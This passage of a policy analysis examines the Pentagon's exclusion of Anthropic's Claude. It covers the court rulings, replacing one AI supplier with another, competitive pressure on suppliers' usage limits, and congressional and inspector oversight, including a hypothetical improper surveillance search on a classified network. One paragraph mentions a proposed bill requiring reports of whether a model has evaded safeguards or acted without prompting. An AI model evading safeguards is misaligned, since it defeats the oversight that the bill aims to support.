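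Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this question. She concluded from the same text and its legislative history that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". A company that writes its limits into a contract isn't deceiving anyone about them. She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor that is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation if the Department considers those restrictions unreasonable. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reverses her position by summarising her as arguing that Anthropic did fall within the definition.

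### Why both rulings stand, and the appeals

The two courts ruled on different government actions. Lin struck down the § 3252 designation and the February orders, while the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 exclusion, which she had no power to review. The D.C. Circuit's decision doesn't bind Lin, because her court is in California, which is part of the Ninth Circuit. The two statutes define supply chain risk differently enough that both courts could have read them correctly.

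Their conclusions about retaliation are harder to reconcile, since the same officials relied on much the same reasons. Perhaps the conclusions differ because Lin judged the measures together, including the insults on social media and the ban on outside dealings. The narrower exclusion looks more like an ordinary response to a failed negotiation.

Together, the rulings let the Department keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. They don't allow the Department to punish contractors for using Claude in unrelated business, and civilian agencies no longer have to obey the president's order to stop using Anthropic's products.

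The government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. In August, the government asked Lin to delay her permanent injunction by seven days, and she refused. An appeal from her final ruling would also go to the Ninth Circuit.

On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision leaves US companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians support the request (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

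A majority of the court's active judges would have to vote for a rehearing. Morse expects them to, because in three major cases since 2018 the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but this case is a natural candidate because it involves a divided panel and a new reading of a little-used statute. The petition was pending when he wrote on 20 November. Granting it would not by itself end Claude's exclusion, because the court declined in April to suspend the exclusion during the litigation.

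### The majority's reading applied to ordinary software

Suppose a company sells the Army mapping software with a licence for 500 users. The contract states the limit, and the program won't open for additional users. During an exercise, extra staff join a headquarters and can't use the software.

On the majority's definitions, the company has "manipulated" the software by arranging how it operates, in order to "deny" a use. It doesn't matter that the company's motive is to get paid. An ordinary licence check therefore seems to meet the definition of a supply chain risk. Before excluding the company, the Army would still have to find that exclusion was necessary for national security and that no milder measure would be enough. Here it could buy more licences instead. These two requirements should protect most suppliers, but the agency makes the findings itself, and the D.C. Circuit gives the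 agency's judgement great weight. In the California case, Lin found only boilerplate on milder measures.

If the licence forbids using the maps to plan air strikes, the Army can't pay to remove that limit, and the company is in much the same position as Anthropic. If the company can also send updates directly to the Army's computers, it has more control over its product than Anthropic had over Claude. A firm that sold one fixed version and could only sue over a breach would pose less risk, since a lawsuit doesn't change how the software works.

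Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to "a private veto over lawful operations". His objection is a good reason to avoid the mapping company, since a commander who can't open a map has the same problem whatever the cause. But the Army can solve that problem by choosing another product. A definition that covers both a saboteur and a company with a strict licence does little to distinguish them, so Henderson's reading fits the statute's purpose better.

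The majority's reading could also cover OpenAI, which the Department now favours. OpenAI says it can update its classifiers on the classified network. If so, it has more power to "arrange, operate, or control" a deployed system than Anthropic ever had. The Department has shown no sign of treating OpenAI as a risk, which suggests that a designation depends more on whether officials trust a supplier than on what the supplier can do. A supplier that wants to keep that trust has a reason to leave terms officials dislike out of its contracts.

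### The effect on other contractors

The March removal order covers Claude in contractors' products as well as in the Department's own systems. The Department's chief information officer told officials to write the prohibition into all current and future defence contracts. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the designation applies only to the use of Claude "as a direct part of contracts" with the Department. On this reading, a contractor could not use Claude to analyse radar data for the Navy but could use it to run its own payroll. *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (Press Rundown, 2026) similarly describes the restriction upheld in September as covering contractors' use of Claude for Pentagon work.

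Products that already contain Claude's output are a harder problem. A contractor may have used the model to write part of a program a year before the ban, and removing that code could mean rebuilding the product. Trade associations told Lin that their members faced "a compliance crisis with no clear guidance" about such cases. A contractor that left the code in and knowingly made a false statement about it to get paid could be sued under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages.

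The effects spread beyond defence before Lin's first injunction. An Anthropic partner switched to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract, and more than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns. Anthropic estimated that if all the measures took effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence-related clients, and billions of dollars in 2026. The actual loss should be smaller, because Lin blocked the broadest measures.

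The September ruling has given contractors a new reason for caution. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, by attorneys at Blank Rome, suggests that they assess whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor with a few Claude subscriptions and a large Pentagon contract may well drop Claude rather than keep it separate from its Pentagon work. If many do, the exclusion will achieve part of what Hegseth wanted from his ban on all dealings with Anthropic, which the Department has conceded he had no authority to impose.

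## Choosing suppliers: dependence, switching and competition

When the Department excluded Anthropic, it had to replace the only large language model publicly known to be running on its classified networks. Vincent reports that Michael told reporters in September that relying on one model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". In its May announcement, the War Department promised an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on a supplier that is slow or costly to replace. Adding suppliers reduces this dependence only if the military can move its work from one to another.

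### Four kinds of dependence

An office depends on a model when its staff have learned how it behaves and built prompts and automated tasks around that behaviour. It depends on a cloud company if the model runs only in that company's accredited data centres. If a contractor has built the model into a product, the office also depends on the contractor to connect a different one. Switching suppliers doesn't change what the contract allows if they all offer the same terms. The Department would be frustrated if all developers insisted on the same red lines, and its critics are frustrated if no developer insists on any.

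| Dependence on | What makes switching hard | Companies on the May list |
|---|---|---|
| A model | Staff habits, prompts and automated tasks designed for it | OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, NVIDIA, Reflection |
| The cloud that runs it | Accreditation, and data already stored there | Microsoft, AWS, Oracle, Google |
| The contractor that builds it into a product | The contractor's control of the surrounding software | None in the main; Palantir is the best-known example |
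| Terms that every supplier shares | A new supplier brings the same terms | All eight, for "lawful operational use" |

The Department hasn't said which role each company fills, so the table groups them by what they mainly sell. Google is in two rows because it has both models and data centres. Amazon also develops models, though nobody has said whether its agreement covers them. NVIDIA's chips run many of the other companies' models, so a flaw in those chips could affect several suppliers at once.

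Palantir isn't on the list, but it controls the software many users need to reach a model. Toh and Mullins trace the military's dependence on AI companies to a decades-long shift towards private suppliers of weapons and technology. An agreement with a model developer does little to reduce that older dependence on private suppliers.

### The public selection criteria

Hegseth's January strategy memo is the best public guide to what the Department wants from a supplier. It makes speed and "model objectivity" primary criteria for buying models.

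The Department of War wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. This favours companies that already run an accredited service, since they can install a new version without starting the security review from scratch. The deadline also leaves little time for testing. Hegseth accepted that risk, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

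The Department has struggled with much looser deadlines. In June, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach the unclassified GenAI.mil platform in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August, after what Tucker (2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*) describes as months of security testing. Updating a model should be quicker than installing a supplier's first model, but the Department hasn't published update times for the classified networks.

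"Model objectivity" is harder to define. The memo rules out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses", and it gave the Department's AI office 90 days, until 9 April, to set benchmarks. The office does not appear to have published any. Testers could easily check whether a model gives the right range for a missile, but it would be much harder to score an answer about whether a war was justified, because the result would depend on who wrote the answer key.

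Suppliers have some reason to worry about who that would be. President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" in a post that Senator Warren's office (2026) quoted in a letter to Hegseth. But there is no sign that the Department used the benchmarks against Anthropic. It excluded the company over contract terms a month before the benchmarks were due.

The memo also requires managers who buy AI to insist on modular interfaces that let another company connect its product "without prime contractor support". If they enforce this, it should make the military less dependent on firms like Palantir. Under the memo, whether an AI system keeps its funding will depend mostly on measures of its use and its effect on missions.

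How the Department chose the eight companies is unknown. The announcement doesn't mention a competition, unsuccessful applicants or test scores. OpenAI, Google and xAI had a head start because the Department had picked them, along with Anthropic, in July 2025 (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). No comparable public record explains the choice of the other five. Michael's remark on CNBC about the mix of suppliers he had wanted suggests that officials were filling categories rather than ranking bidders. That would be a sensible way to avoid vendor lock, but it would also make selection weak evidence of how good a company's model is.

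### Replacing Claude

The removal of Claude is the best available test of how hard it is to switch suppliers. Twelve days before the break, a senior official said any decision to drop Anthropic would require "an orderly replacement" (Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026)). The order of 6 March gave the Department 180 days, until 2 September. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the head of the Department's AI office, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products used in the Iran operations (Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)).

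Replacing the model was apparently easier than reworking the software around it. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir calls it "simple to swap out the models". But two people familiar with Maven told Reuters in March that many of its prompts and workflows had been made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of them said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the system.

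Security certification was another obstacle. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. An official said that, without the tools they had been using, staff were doing some searches of large datasets by hand, in programs such as Microsoft Excel. Developers expected to lose the AI agents they had built to sift through data.

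These accounts are mostly anonymous and come from people who disliked the order. They also show that staff deliberately delayed the switch, so technical difficulty was not the only reason it took time. A Pentagon technologist said colleagues were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building workflows with Claude, and a chief information officer at a federal agency planned to stall in the hope of a settlement.

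Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon adviser, told Scientific American about a less visible drawback of switching models. People who have used one model for months know which of its answers to check. A new model makes different mistakes, and for a while its users will keep checking for the old ones. This is a nuisance in an office that drafts travel policy, but it could be deadly in one that reviews targets. The Department was making the change during a war.

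Michael didn't say what his September figure of about 90% measured. It could have measured users, systems or the volume of requests, and the remaining tenth may have been the hardest part.

The Department seems to have stopped using Claude. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news article that relies on the BBC, reported this on 6 October. Counting from the order's deadline, the delay was closer to one month than the roughly two the article gives. The phase-out took seven months, much less than Saunders estimated. Perhaps certification was easier than he expected, or perhaps officials waived some of it, as the January memo encourages them to do. The Department hasn't explained the difference, and it has published no figure for the cost.

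It is less clear whether the replacements are as good. Michael reported that Maven users prefer ChatGPT and find Grok faster, but an IT contractor told Reuters in March that Claude was "the best" and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both could be right about Grok, since a model can be fast and inconsistent. Maven users may also have compared a new ChatGPT with an older Claude, because the Department was unlikely to install new versions of a product it was removing.

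Toh and Mullins wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude. That fairly describes the public evidence, but the reports they link to on the difficulty of removing it date from March. No outsider has published a test comparing the old and new models on the same military tasks.

The switch changed the model inside Maven but left Maven in place, so it did not reduce the Department's dependence on Palantir. Palantir's Maven-related contracts could be worth more than $1 billion, according to Reuters. Replacing Maven would be a much larger job than replacing the model.

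### The case for several suppliers

Michael's main argument is that the lead in AI changes too often for the Department to rely on one company. He asked what would have happened if the Department's only model "hadn't kept up with the frontier", and said that the leader changes every month, "maybe every week". With several models, an office can switch to the best one for its task. The Department can also bargain harder over price and keep working if a supplier fails or leaves. Analysts could put the same question to two models and look more closely where the answers differ, though models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

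Having several models also protects against breakdowns, but how much depends on where they run. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of three models is unavailable 2% of the time. An office with only one of them has no AI for about 175 hours a year. If an office has all three, and they run on separate clouds and fail independently, all are down at once 0.0008% of the time (0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02), or about four minutes a year.

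If all three models run on one cloud, and that cloud causes half of each model's downtime, then the cloud is down 1% of the time and no model is available during those outages. The office loses about 88 hours a year, more than a thousand times as many as with separate clouds.

| Arrangement | Share of time with no model | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 2% | About 175 hours |
| Three models on separate clouds | 0.0008% | About 4 minutes |
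| Three models on one cloud | About 1% | About 88 hours |

If a shared cloud caused all the downtime, three models would be no better than one. The four-minute figure for separate clouds is also too optimistic, because they may still share a network, a power supply or faulty software, and an enemy might attack them all on the same day. The Department hasn't said which models share a cloud on the classified networks, so outsiders can't tell which row best matches its situation.

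The calculation also assumes that users can switch instantly. If an office's usual model fails 20 times a year and moving to another takes 15 minutes each time, the office loses five hours a year. Software that makes switching easy would help that office far more than a fourth supplier would. The January memo's rule on modular interfaces may therefore improve reliability more than the number of suppliers on the May list does.

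Having several models protects the Department if a developer withdraws or falls behind, even if they all run on one cloud. But each supplier's staff must be cleared, its software secured and its new versions tested, and every extra product gives attackers another possible way in. The 30-day target increases this work.

A further objection is that the Department wants the widest choice but has shut out one of the leading developers. Officials familiar with Claude told Reuters in March that people across the federal government saw Anthropic's models as more capable than their rivals. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* that agencies were asking in June for Mythos, Anthropic's cybersecurity model, while the White House gave them no guidance on using it. If the lead can change within weeks, as Michael argues, it will sometimes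 pass to Anthropic, and the Department will then be without the best model.

The Department can argue that a model it doesn't trust adds nothing to its security, and that its position has improved because it had one language model on the classified networks in February and at least two in Maven by September. That is a gain, but the Department could have made it without removing Claude.

Anthropic's exclusion also created openings for smaller companies. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) described generals, combatant commanders and investors calling small defence start-ups. Such firms can take over particular jobs and so reduce dependence on the big companies, though few could afford to train a frontier model.

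### Does competition weaken suppliers' limits?

Avoiding vendor lock makes suppliers easier to replace, so it also reduces the Department's need to accept their conditions, which officials may welcome and critics may fear. Anthropic had flat prohibitions while Claude was the only model on the classified networks. OpenAI, which signed in February as Anthropic was leaving, got limits tied to existing law. By April, when Google made its deal, the Department already had OpenAI, and Google reportedly accepted "should not" wording and gave up any veto. The May announcement mentions only lawful use.

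This sequence is thin evidence that each new agreement weakened the next company's bargaining position, because it covers only three sets of terms, and Google's come from one anonymous source. Google may not have wanted stricter terms, since Semafor reports that it had already accepted an "all lawful use" clause for GenAI.mil. OpenAI's terms became stricter days after it signed, when it added the wording on purchased data following what Scientific American calls "massive internal and public backlash". Companies also compete for staff and ordinary customers, who may want limits that the Pentagon doesn't.

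Fear could also explain the pattern, because companies that signed after February had seen what happened to Anthropic when it refused. Within days of the ban, ten defence start-ups backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures were replacing Claude in their military work, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Vincent reported that 17 former officials warned in an October legal brief that the appeals court's ruling for the Department would "threaten all defense contractors".

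Competition and fear of exclusion probably reinforced each other. The threat of exclusion was credible because the Department had other suppliers, and losing a contract to a rival does more harm when the loser may also be barred from subcontracts. A final court victory for Anthropic would encourage other suppliers to ask for limits if fear was the main cause, but it would change little if competition was, because the Department could still choose whichever supplier asked for the fewest limits.

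Suppliers still compete for users after the contracts are signed. Suppose ChatGPT refuses an analyst's request to profile the organisers of a protest. If Grok is available in the same software, the analyst can try the request there. OpenAI has kept its promise, but the organisers are no better off unless Grok refuses too. A model that refuses often will lose users to one that doesn't, and the January memo adds to the pressure to refuse less by tying funding to use. That shift in users is good when the refusals are needless, but usage figures alone won't show whether they were.

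OpenAI's reply to the charge that it undercut Anthropic is that it asked the Department to offer the same terms to every AI company. If all of them had accepted, no supplier could have won business by dropping OpenAI's limits, and the same contractual rule would have applied to each model. It would also be legally safer for the Department to offer common terms than for the companies to agree on them privately, because rivals who fix terms together risk breaking antitrust law.

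The request doesn't seem to have had that effect, since Google's reported terms are looser than OpenAI's on surveillance, weapons and control of safeguards. Perhaps the Department never made Google the offer, or Google turned it down. In a letter of 23 March, Warren asked Hegseth whether other suppliers of classified AI would get OpenAI's terms, and requested an answer by 6 April. No reply appears to be public.

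Offering every company the same terms is also weaker than requiring them, because a company that hopes to win work by being more accommodating has no reason to accept limits that its customer doesn't want. OpenAI's request is evidence that it saw the danger of companies competing to offer the loosest terms. It could have refused to sign unless the same terms applied to everyone, and it had the leverage to do so in late February, when the Department urgently needed a replacement for Claude. Instead it signed on 27 February, the same day that Hegseth announced Anthropic's exclusion.

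## Oversight by Congress, inspectors and the public

A supplier can see little of what the military does with its model on a classified network, so public bodies do most of the checking. Oversight involves the powers to learn of a use, judge it and stop it, and a body can have one of these without the others. For example, an inspector may read every record of a surveillance programme but have no authority to end it. Congress can ban the programme, but may never learn that it exists.

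### Who can know, judge and stop

| Body | How it can learn of a use | How it can judge the use | Whether it can stop the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Secret briefings, required reports, subpoenas | Hearings and reports | Only if Congress passes a law or withholds money |
| The Department's inspector general | Complaints, audits, access to records | Investigations and findings | No, but it can refer suspected crimes to prosecutors |
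| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Audits, mostly at Congress's request | Public and classified reports | No |
| The Department's testing office | Test plans and results | Reports on whether a system works | No, but a bad report can delay a system |
| The Department's intelligence-oversight and civil-liberties officials | Reports that units must file on suspected breaches | Legal and policy reviews | Only by persuading the chain of command |
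| The public | Information requests, lawsuits, the press | Debate about whatever comes out | No |

Only the commander in charge, and the officials above that commander, can stop a use the same day.

By law, the executive branch must keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities and promptly report illegal ones. Separate rules cover reports on military operations to the armed services committees. These duties apply to operations and programmes rather than software, so a committee could be fully briefed on a strike without being told about the use of a language model.

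The inspector general can demand documents and interview staff, but the Secretary may block an inquiry that needs access to operational plans or intelligence. If that happens, the inspector general must tell Congress. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, can examine how the Department buys and manages AI, but it has weaker rights to intelligence records.

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether major systems work in realistic conditions. It isn't clear how much the office has examined the commercial models. Soon after the July 2025 awards, reporters asked the Department whether it had vetted the four companies' models beforehand. An official gave a general statement about "risk management practices" and declined to elaborate, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*.

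Several of these bodies lost staff or leaders in 2025 and 2026. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Department's inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen other inspectors general. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate anyone. In September 2025, Hegseth said he would overhaul the complaints system and end anonymous complaints. The head of GAO, Gene Dodaro, finished his term in December 2025. Trump also removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, leaving it without a quorum.

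Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now scientist, told DefenseScoop in 2025 that the Department had cut the testing office in half. The office now also faces the proposed two-thirds budget cut. Senator Warren's office objected to what it called the "decimation" of offices that Congress had set up to prevent and investigate civilian deaths. These cuts came while the Department was trying to install new models within 30 days of release, leaving fewer people to do more checks.

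### The senators' letters

Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth on 23 March 2026, and Mark Warner and five other senators wrote to several AI suppliers two days later. All seven are Democrats, then the minority party, so they could ask questions but couldn't issue subpoenas.

Warren asked for the full contract language that the Department had offered to OpenAI and Anthropic, and asked how the two versions differed. She also asked whether the Department buys bulk data such as phone locations, whether it analyses that data with AI, and whether it uses AI to help choose which Americans to watch. On weapons, she asked how officials decide what counts as an "appropriate" level of human judgement and how they check targeting information that an AI model produces. She requested answers by 6 April, unclassified as far as possible.

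Warner's group of senators asked each company nine questions, with a deadline of 3 April. Besides the questions about autonomous weapons, they asked which models the Department had received and on which networks. The two most useful questions were whether cleared engineers have a way to alert "uncleared corporate leadership" to misuse, and when a company would tell Congress about unlawful or unethical use. The senators also asked whether any contract term restricts a company from telling Congress. The published terms don't cover any of this.

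Another of the nine questions is about protections against bulk surveillance of Americans "in violation of the law", according to the Office of Senator Warner. That wording is too narrow, because a supplier could answer truthfully without mentioning purchased data, which the government can generally analyse legally. Warren's question about commercial data covers that gap, but she sent it to the Department, not the suppliers.

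None of the recipients is known to have published a reply. A partial answer on targeting came in June, when the head of the Department's AI office swore in a court filing in a lawsuit against xAI that a government version of Grok had contributed to work in Maven. The military had used that work to attack 2,000 separate targets in four days of the Iran war, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). The reported statement doesn't specify what Grok did, so Warren's question about checking the results remains unanswered.

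### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, so the act is the most likely route for rules on military AI. The fiscal 2026 act already contains some, which mostly instruct the Department to supervise itself. LawAI, a legal research institute, says they include a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models, a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons, and a steering committee on the future of AI.

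The fiscal 2027 bill could go further. The House passed its version on 22 July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. The next day, when the bill was still a draft, *Congress is putting Iran war and counter-cartel oversight, and more, into law* (Myers, 2026) described provisions meant to rein in Hegseth.

The Senate committee's June draft had the most detailed AI rules. Its requirements for human control and targeting records would put much of Directive 3000.09 into statute, where the Secretary couldn't rewrite it. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would also create a central record of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would ban using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, though not for choosing nuclear targets. The testing office would have to confirm that systems work against an enemy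 who adapts, which would be difficult with a third of its budget.

The draft bill would do the least about domestic surveillance, which current law also restricts the least. The Arms Control Association found the draft less specific on this subject than other Democratic proposals.

The House committee's version was shorter and left more to the Department, directing it to update its autonomy policy and consider many of the same issues. A House Armed Services Committee summary lists that section directly after one on deploying AI models rapidly.

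How many of the Senate's rules survived the negotiations is unconfirmed. The compromise, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has a research and testing part with sections on the testing office's deputy directors, the availability of the office's annual reports, and a trial of automated tools to protect the data in AI systems. Judging by their titles, these sections would help with testing and security but wouldn't restrict what the military may do with a model.

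### The stand-alone bills

Senators have also introduced separate bills, and none appears to have passed on its own. Some did shape the Senate committee's draft.

| Bill and sponsors | Main requirements | Place in the Senate committee's draft |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | No nuclear launch by AI, no autonomous killing without human authorisation, no AI spying on Americans | A ban on nuclear launch by AI |
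| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | Extra controls on high-consequence uses, and no AI in nuclear targeting | Omits the nuclear-targeting ban |
| HALO Act (Schiff) | A clear chain of command, records of targeting decisions, protection for whistleblowers | Also requires targeting records |
| Responsible AI Defense Act (Coons and Reed) | Review, testing and certification of autonomous weapons and military AI | Most of the text |
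| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act (Kelly) | Design, testing and training that let commanders understand and control weapons | Substantial parts |
| WARP Act (Kelly and Cotton) | An assessment of how AI affects military skills | Included |
| Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act (Banks and Gillibrand) | Security and incident reports from large AI contractors | Not included; the bill came later |

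Slotkin's bill comes closest to writing Anthropic's two red lines into law. MeriTalk reports that she introduced it on 17 March and argued that Congress was "behind in putting left and right limits" on AI. The bill allows exceptions in "extraordinary circumstances". One critic quoted by Responsible Statecraft thought that leaving "appropriate" human judgement undefined could make the bill meaningless. Another commentator considered the exceptions strict, but conceded that a determined Department would find a way around Congress. The bill does contain one concrete test. According to Just Security, before using AI in decisions on force, the Department would have to show that the AI's error rate is no higher than that of trained human operators, which is evidence the dispute over Claude's reliability lacks.

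The Gillibrand bill counts "intelligence support to lethal targeting" and "homeland-facing surveillance or monitoring" as high-consequence (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). It would therefore apply to a model that only summarises reports for a targeting officer, a use that Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover.

None of the six bills that Just Security compared fully defines meaningful human control or sets a minimum time for it. Axios reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, arguing that a person needs at least a few seconds to avoid becoming a rubber stamp. A fixed minimum is easy to enforce, but this one is very low. An officer who approved 200 targets in an hour, at 18 seconds each, would comply.

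The bill from Jim Banks, a Republican, and Gillibrand would require companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more to tell the Department who can access their models' weights and whether a model has evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. They would also have to report security incidents such as stolen weights within 72 hours and serious flaws within seven days, and certify every 90 days that their information is still accurate, according to Vincent.

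These are sensible requirements for a customer to make, but the information would go from the companies to the Department. Nothing Vincent describes would help Congress or anyone else learn how the Department uses the models. It could also be unclear whether the threshold covers OpenAI's prototype agreement, which is well above it if the ceiling counts but was far below it in March if only committed money counts.

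Schiff's bill would do more to expose misuse. The records it requires would let an investigator reconstruct a decision, and Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout* reports that the bill would protect whistleblowers. That protection matters because records on a classified network are of little use unless someone who knows about them can safely point them out.

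### Pressure from staff, customers and reporters

OpenAI announced in March that the Department would convene a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and officials. Such a group could compare suppliers and find problems that no single company would notice. No membership list, agenda or finding appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether the group has achieved anything. Even if it is active, the Department and the firms that sell to it would all have reasons to keep embarrassing news private.

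Google signed the classified deal despite a letter from more than 600 employees in its AI and cloud divisions, many of them from DeepMind, asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to reject it. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026) reports that the employees argued Google could no longer monitor its AI once it was on a classified network.

By contrast, a staff revolt in 2018 ended with Google giving up its work on Project Maven, the programme that grew into the Maven Smart System. Employees have less influence now, partly because such work is no longer limited to a single unusual contract. Google has dropped its ban on weapons work, and several rivals are ready to replace it. The letter did create a record of the monitoring problem from people who build the models.

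The backlash against OpenAI led to the March wording on purchased data, so its critics achieved more than Google's staff did. OpenAI's critics objected to a specific clause that they could quote, and the company had customers to lose. Most of the Google staff who objected to their company's contract presumably hadn't seen it.

The Intercept's lawsuit produced the first official evidence of how closely the companies work with the military, and exposed the dispute over "minimal refusal rates". But the documents did not become public until September 2026, about fourteen months after the original deals, and Biddle was still waiting for most of those about the classified networks. Information requests can uncover the rules for using a model, but they are a poor way to learn how it was used, because records of secret operations are exempt.

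### An improper search on a Top Secret system

Suppose a reporter publishes a story about a failed raid, and a colonel on a combatant command's intelligence staff wants to know who talked to her. He tells an analyst to load purchased phone-location records into a language model on an IL7 system and use it to list everyone who met her in the past three months. Nobody has authorised an investigation, so the search breaks the Department's rules.

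At first, only the colonel and the analyst know about the search. The analyst can refuse to run it, and the model might also refuse if the prompt shows that the target is a reporter. If neither refuses, the system may log the request, but somebody would have to read the log to notice it, and one search among thousands won't stand out.

The supplier might find out about a misuse of its model if its classifier flags the prompt or an engineer is working in the office that day. The engineer could complain to the command. Telling the company's chief executive would be harder, since passing classified details to someone without clearance is a crime. The company could end the contract, but it would have to explain why without revealing what happened.

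The analyst's official route is the intelligence-oversight system. Department rules require staff to report questionable intelligence activities, and these reports go up to a senior official in the Secretary's office. This is the quickest way to stop the search because the colonel's superiors can order him to end it, but it works badly if they want to find the journalist's source as much as he does.

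The analyst could instead go to the inspector general, who could seize the logs, interview the colonel and refer the case to prosecutors. The Secretary could block the inquiry on intelligence grounds, but would have to notify Congress. Only two people knew about the search, so the colonel would probably guess who had reported it even if the complaint were anonymous. But Hegseth has promised to end anonymous complaints, and an analyst who has to sign the complaint may never file it.

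The Department should tell the intelligence committees about the search if it concludes that the search was illegal, but it may see nothing to report if its lawyers decide that the colonel was doing legitimate counterintelligence. A whistleblower law lets the analyst take an urgent concern to the committees, normally after going to the inspector general. Members could then question the Secretary in a closed hearing, subpoena the logs if a majority agreed, and eventually cut off funding. GAO could audit the command's use of AI at a committee's request, but it would have no reason to look until the committee knew about the search. The testing office would have no role, because the software worked as intended.

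The reporter would probably never know about the search. If she asked for her records, the Department could refuse to confirm or deny that any existed. She could sue only if she could show that the search had affected her. She would need a leak to show that, and the leaker would risk prison.

In this case, whether the search comes to light depends almost entirely on the analyst's courage to report it. If someone outside the command were required to review a sample of logs, that review could reveal the search even if the analyst said nothing. The Senate committee's incident record wouldn't do this, because it covers systems that fail or behave unexpectedly, and this system did what the colonel wanted.

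### Should the Department publish the terms of use?

The Department has some good reasons to keep the agreements secret. Publishing a full contract could reveal which models run on which networks and how the military plans to use them. An enemy who knew that a person had to approve every strike might attack in ways that left no time for approval. A detailed description of a classifier would help a user word a request to avoid it, which may be a fair reason to withhold part of OpenAI's "System Oversight" section. Companies also have prices and technical methods to protect from competitors.

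These reasons are much weaker for the clauses on permitted purposes, prohibited uses and who may change the safeguards. The Department already publishes Directive 3000.09 and its manual on intelligence about US persons, which both reveal more about how it operates than the phrase "any lawful government purpose" does. OpenAI has published its main clauses, and a court has described Anthropic's old limits in a public order. The Department has identified no harm from either disclosure. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Department's former AI centre, told DefenseScoop that he owed it to people to discuss testing publicly and had done so without revealing anything sensitive.

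Publishing the contract clauses might make negotiations harder, because officials may accept a restriction in private that they would resist in public for fear that every other supplier will ask for it. But publication could also help the Department, which now has to ask the public to take its word on whether Google's limits are as weak as the leak suggests and whether OpenAI's final contract omits "minimal refusal rates". People could check both against the published text.

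Publishing the terms would let Congress see what each supplier has agreed to without relying on leaks and press statements. It would also give members of the armed forces who doubt an order something to check it against. It would not have helped the reporter, because the terms wouldn't reveal individual searches or the legal opinions behind them. The Department could release these terms for all eight companies and keep the deployment details, prices and technical annexes secret.
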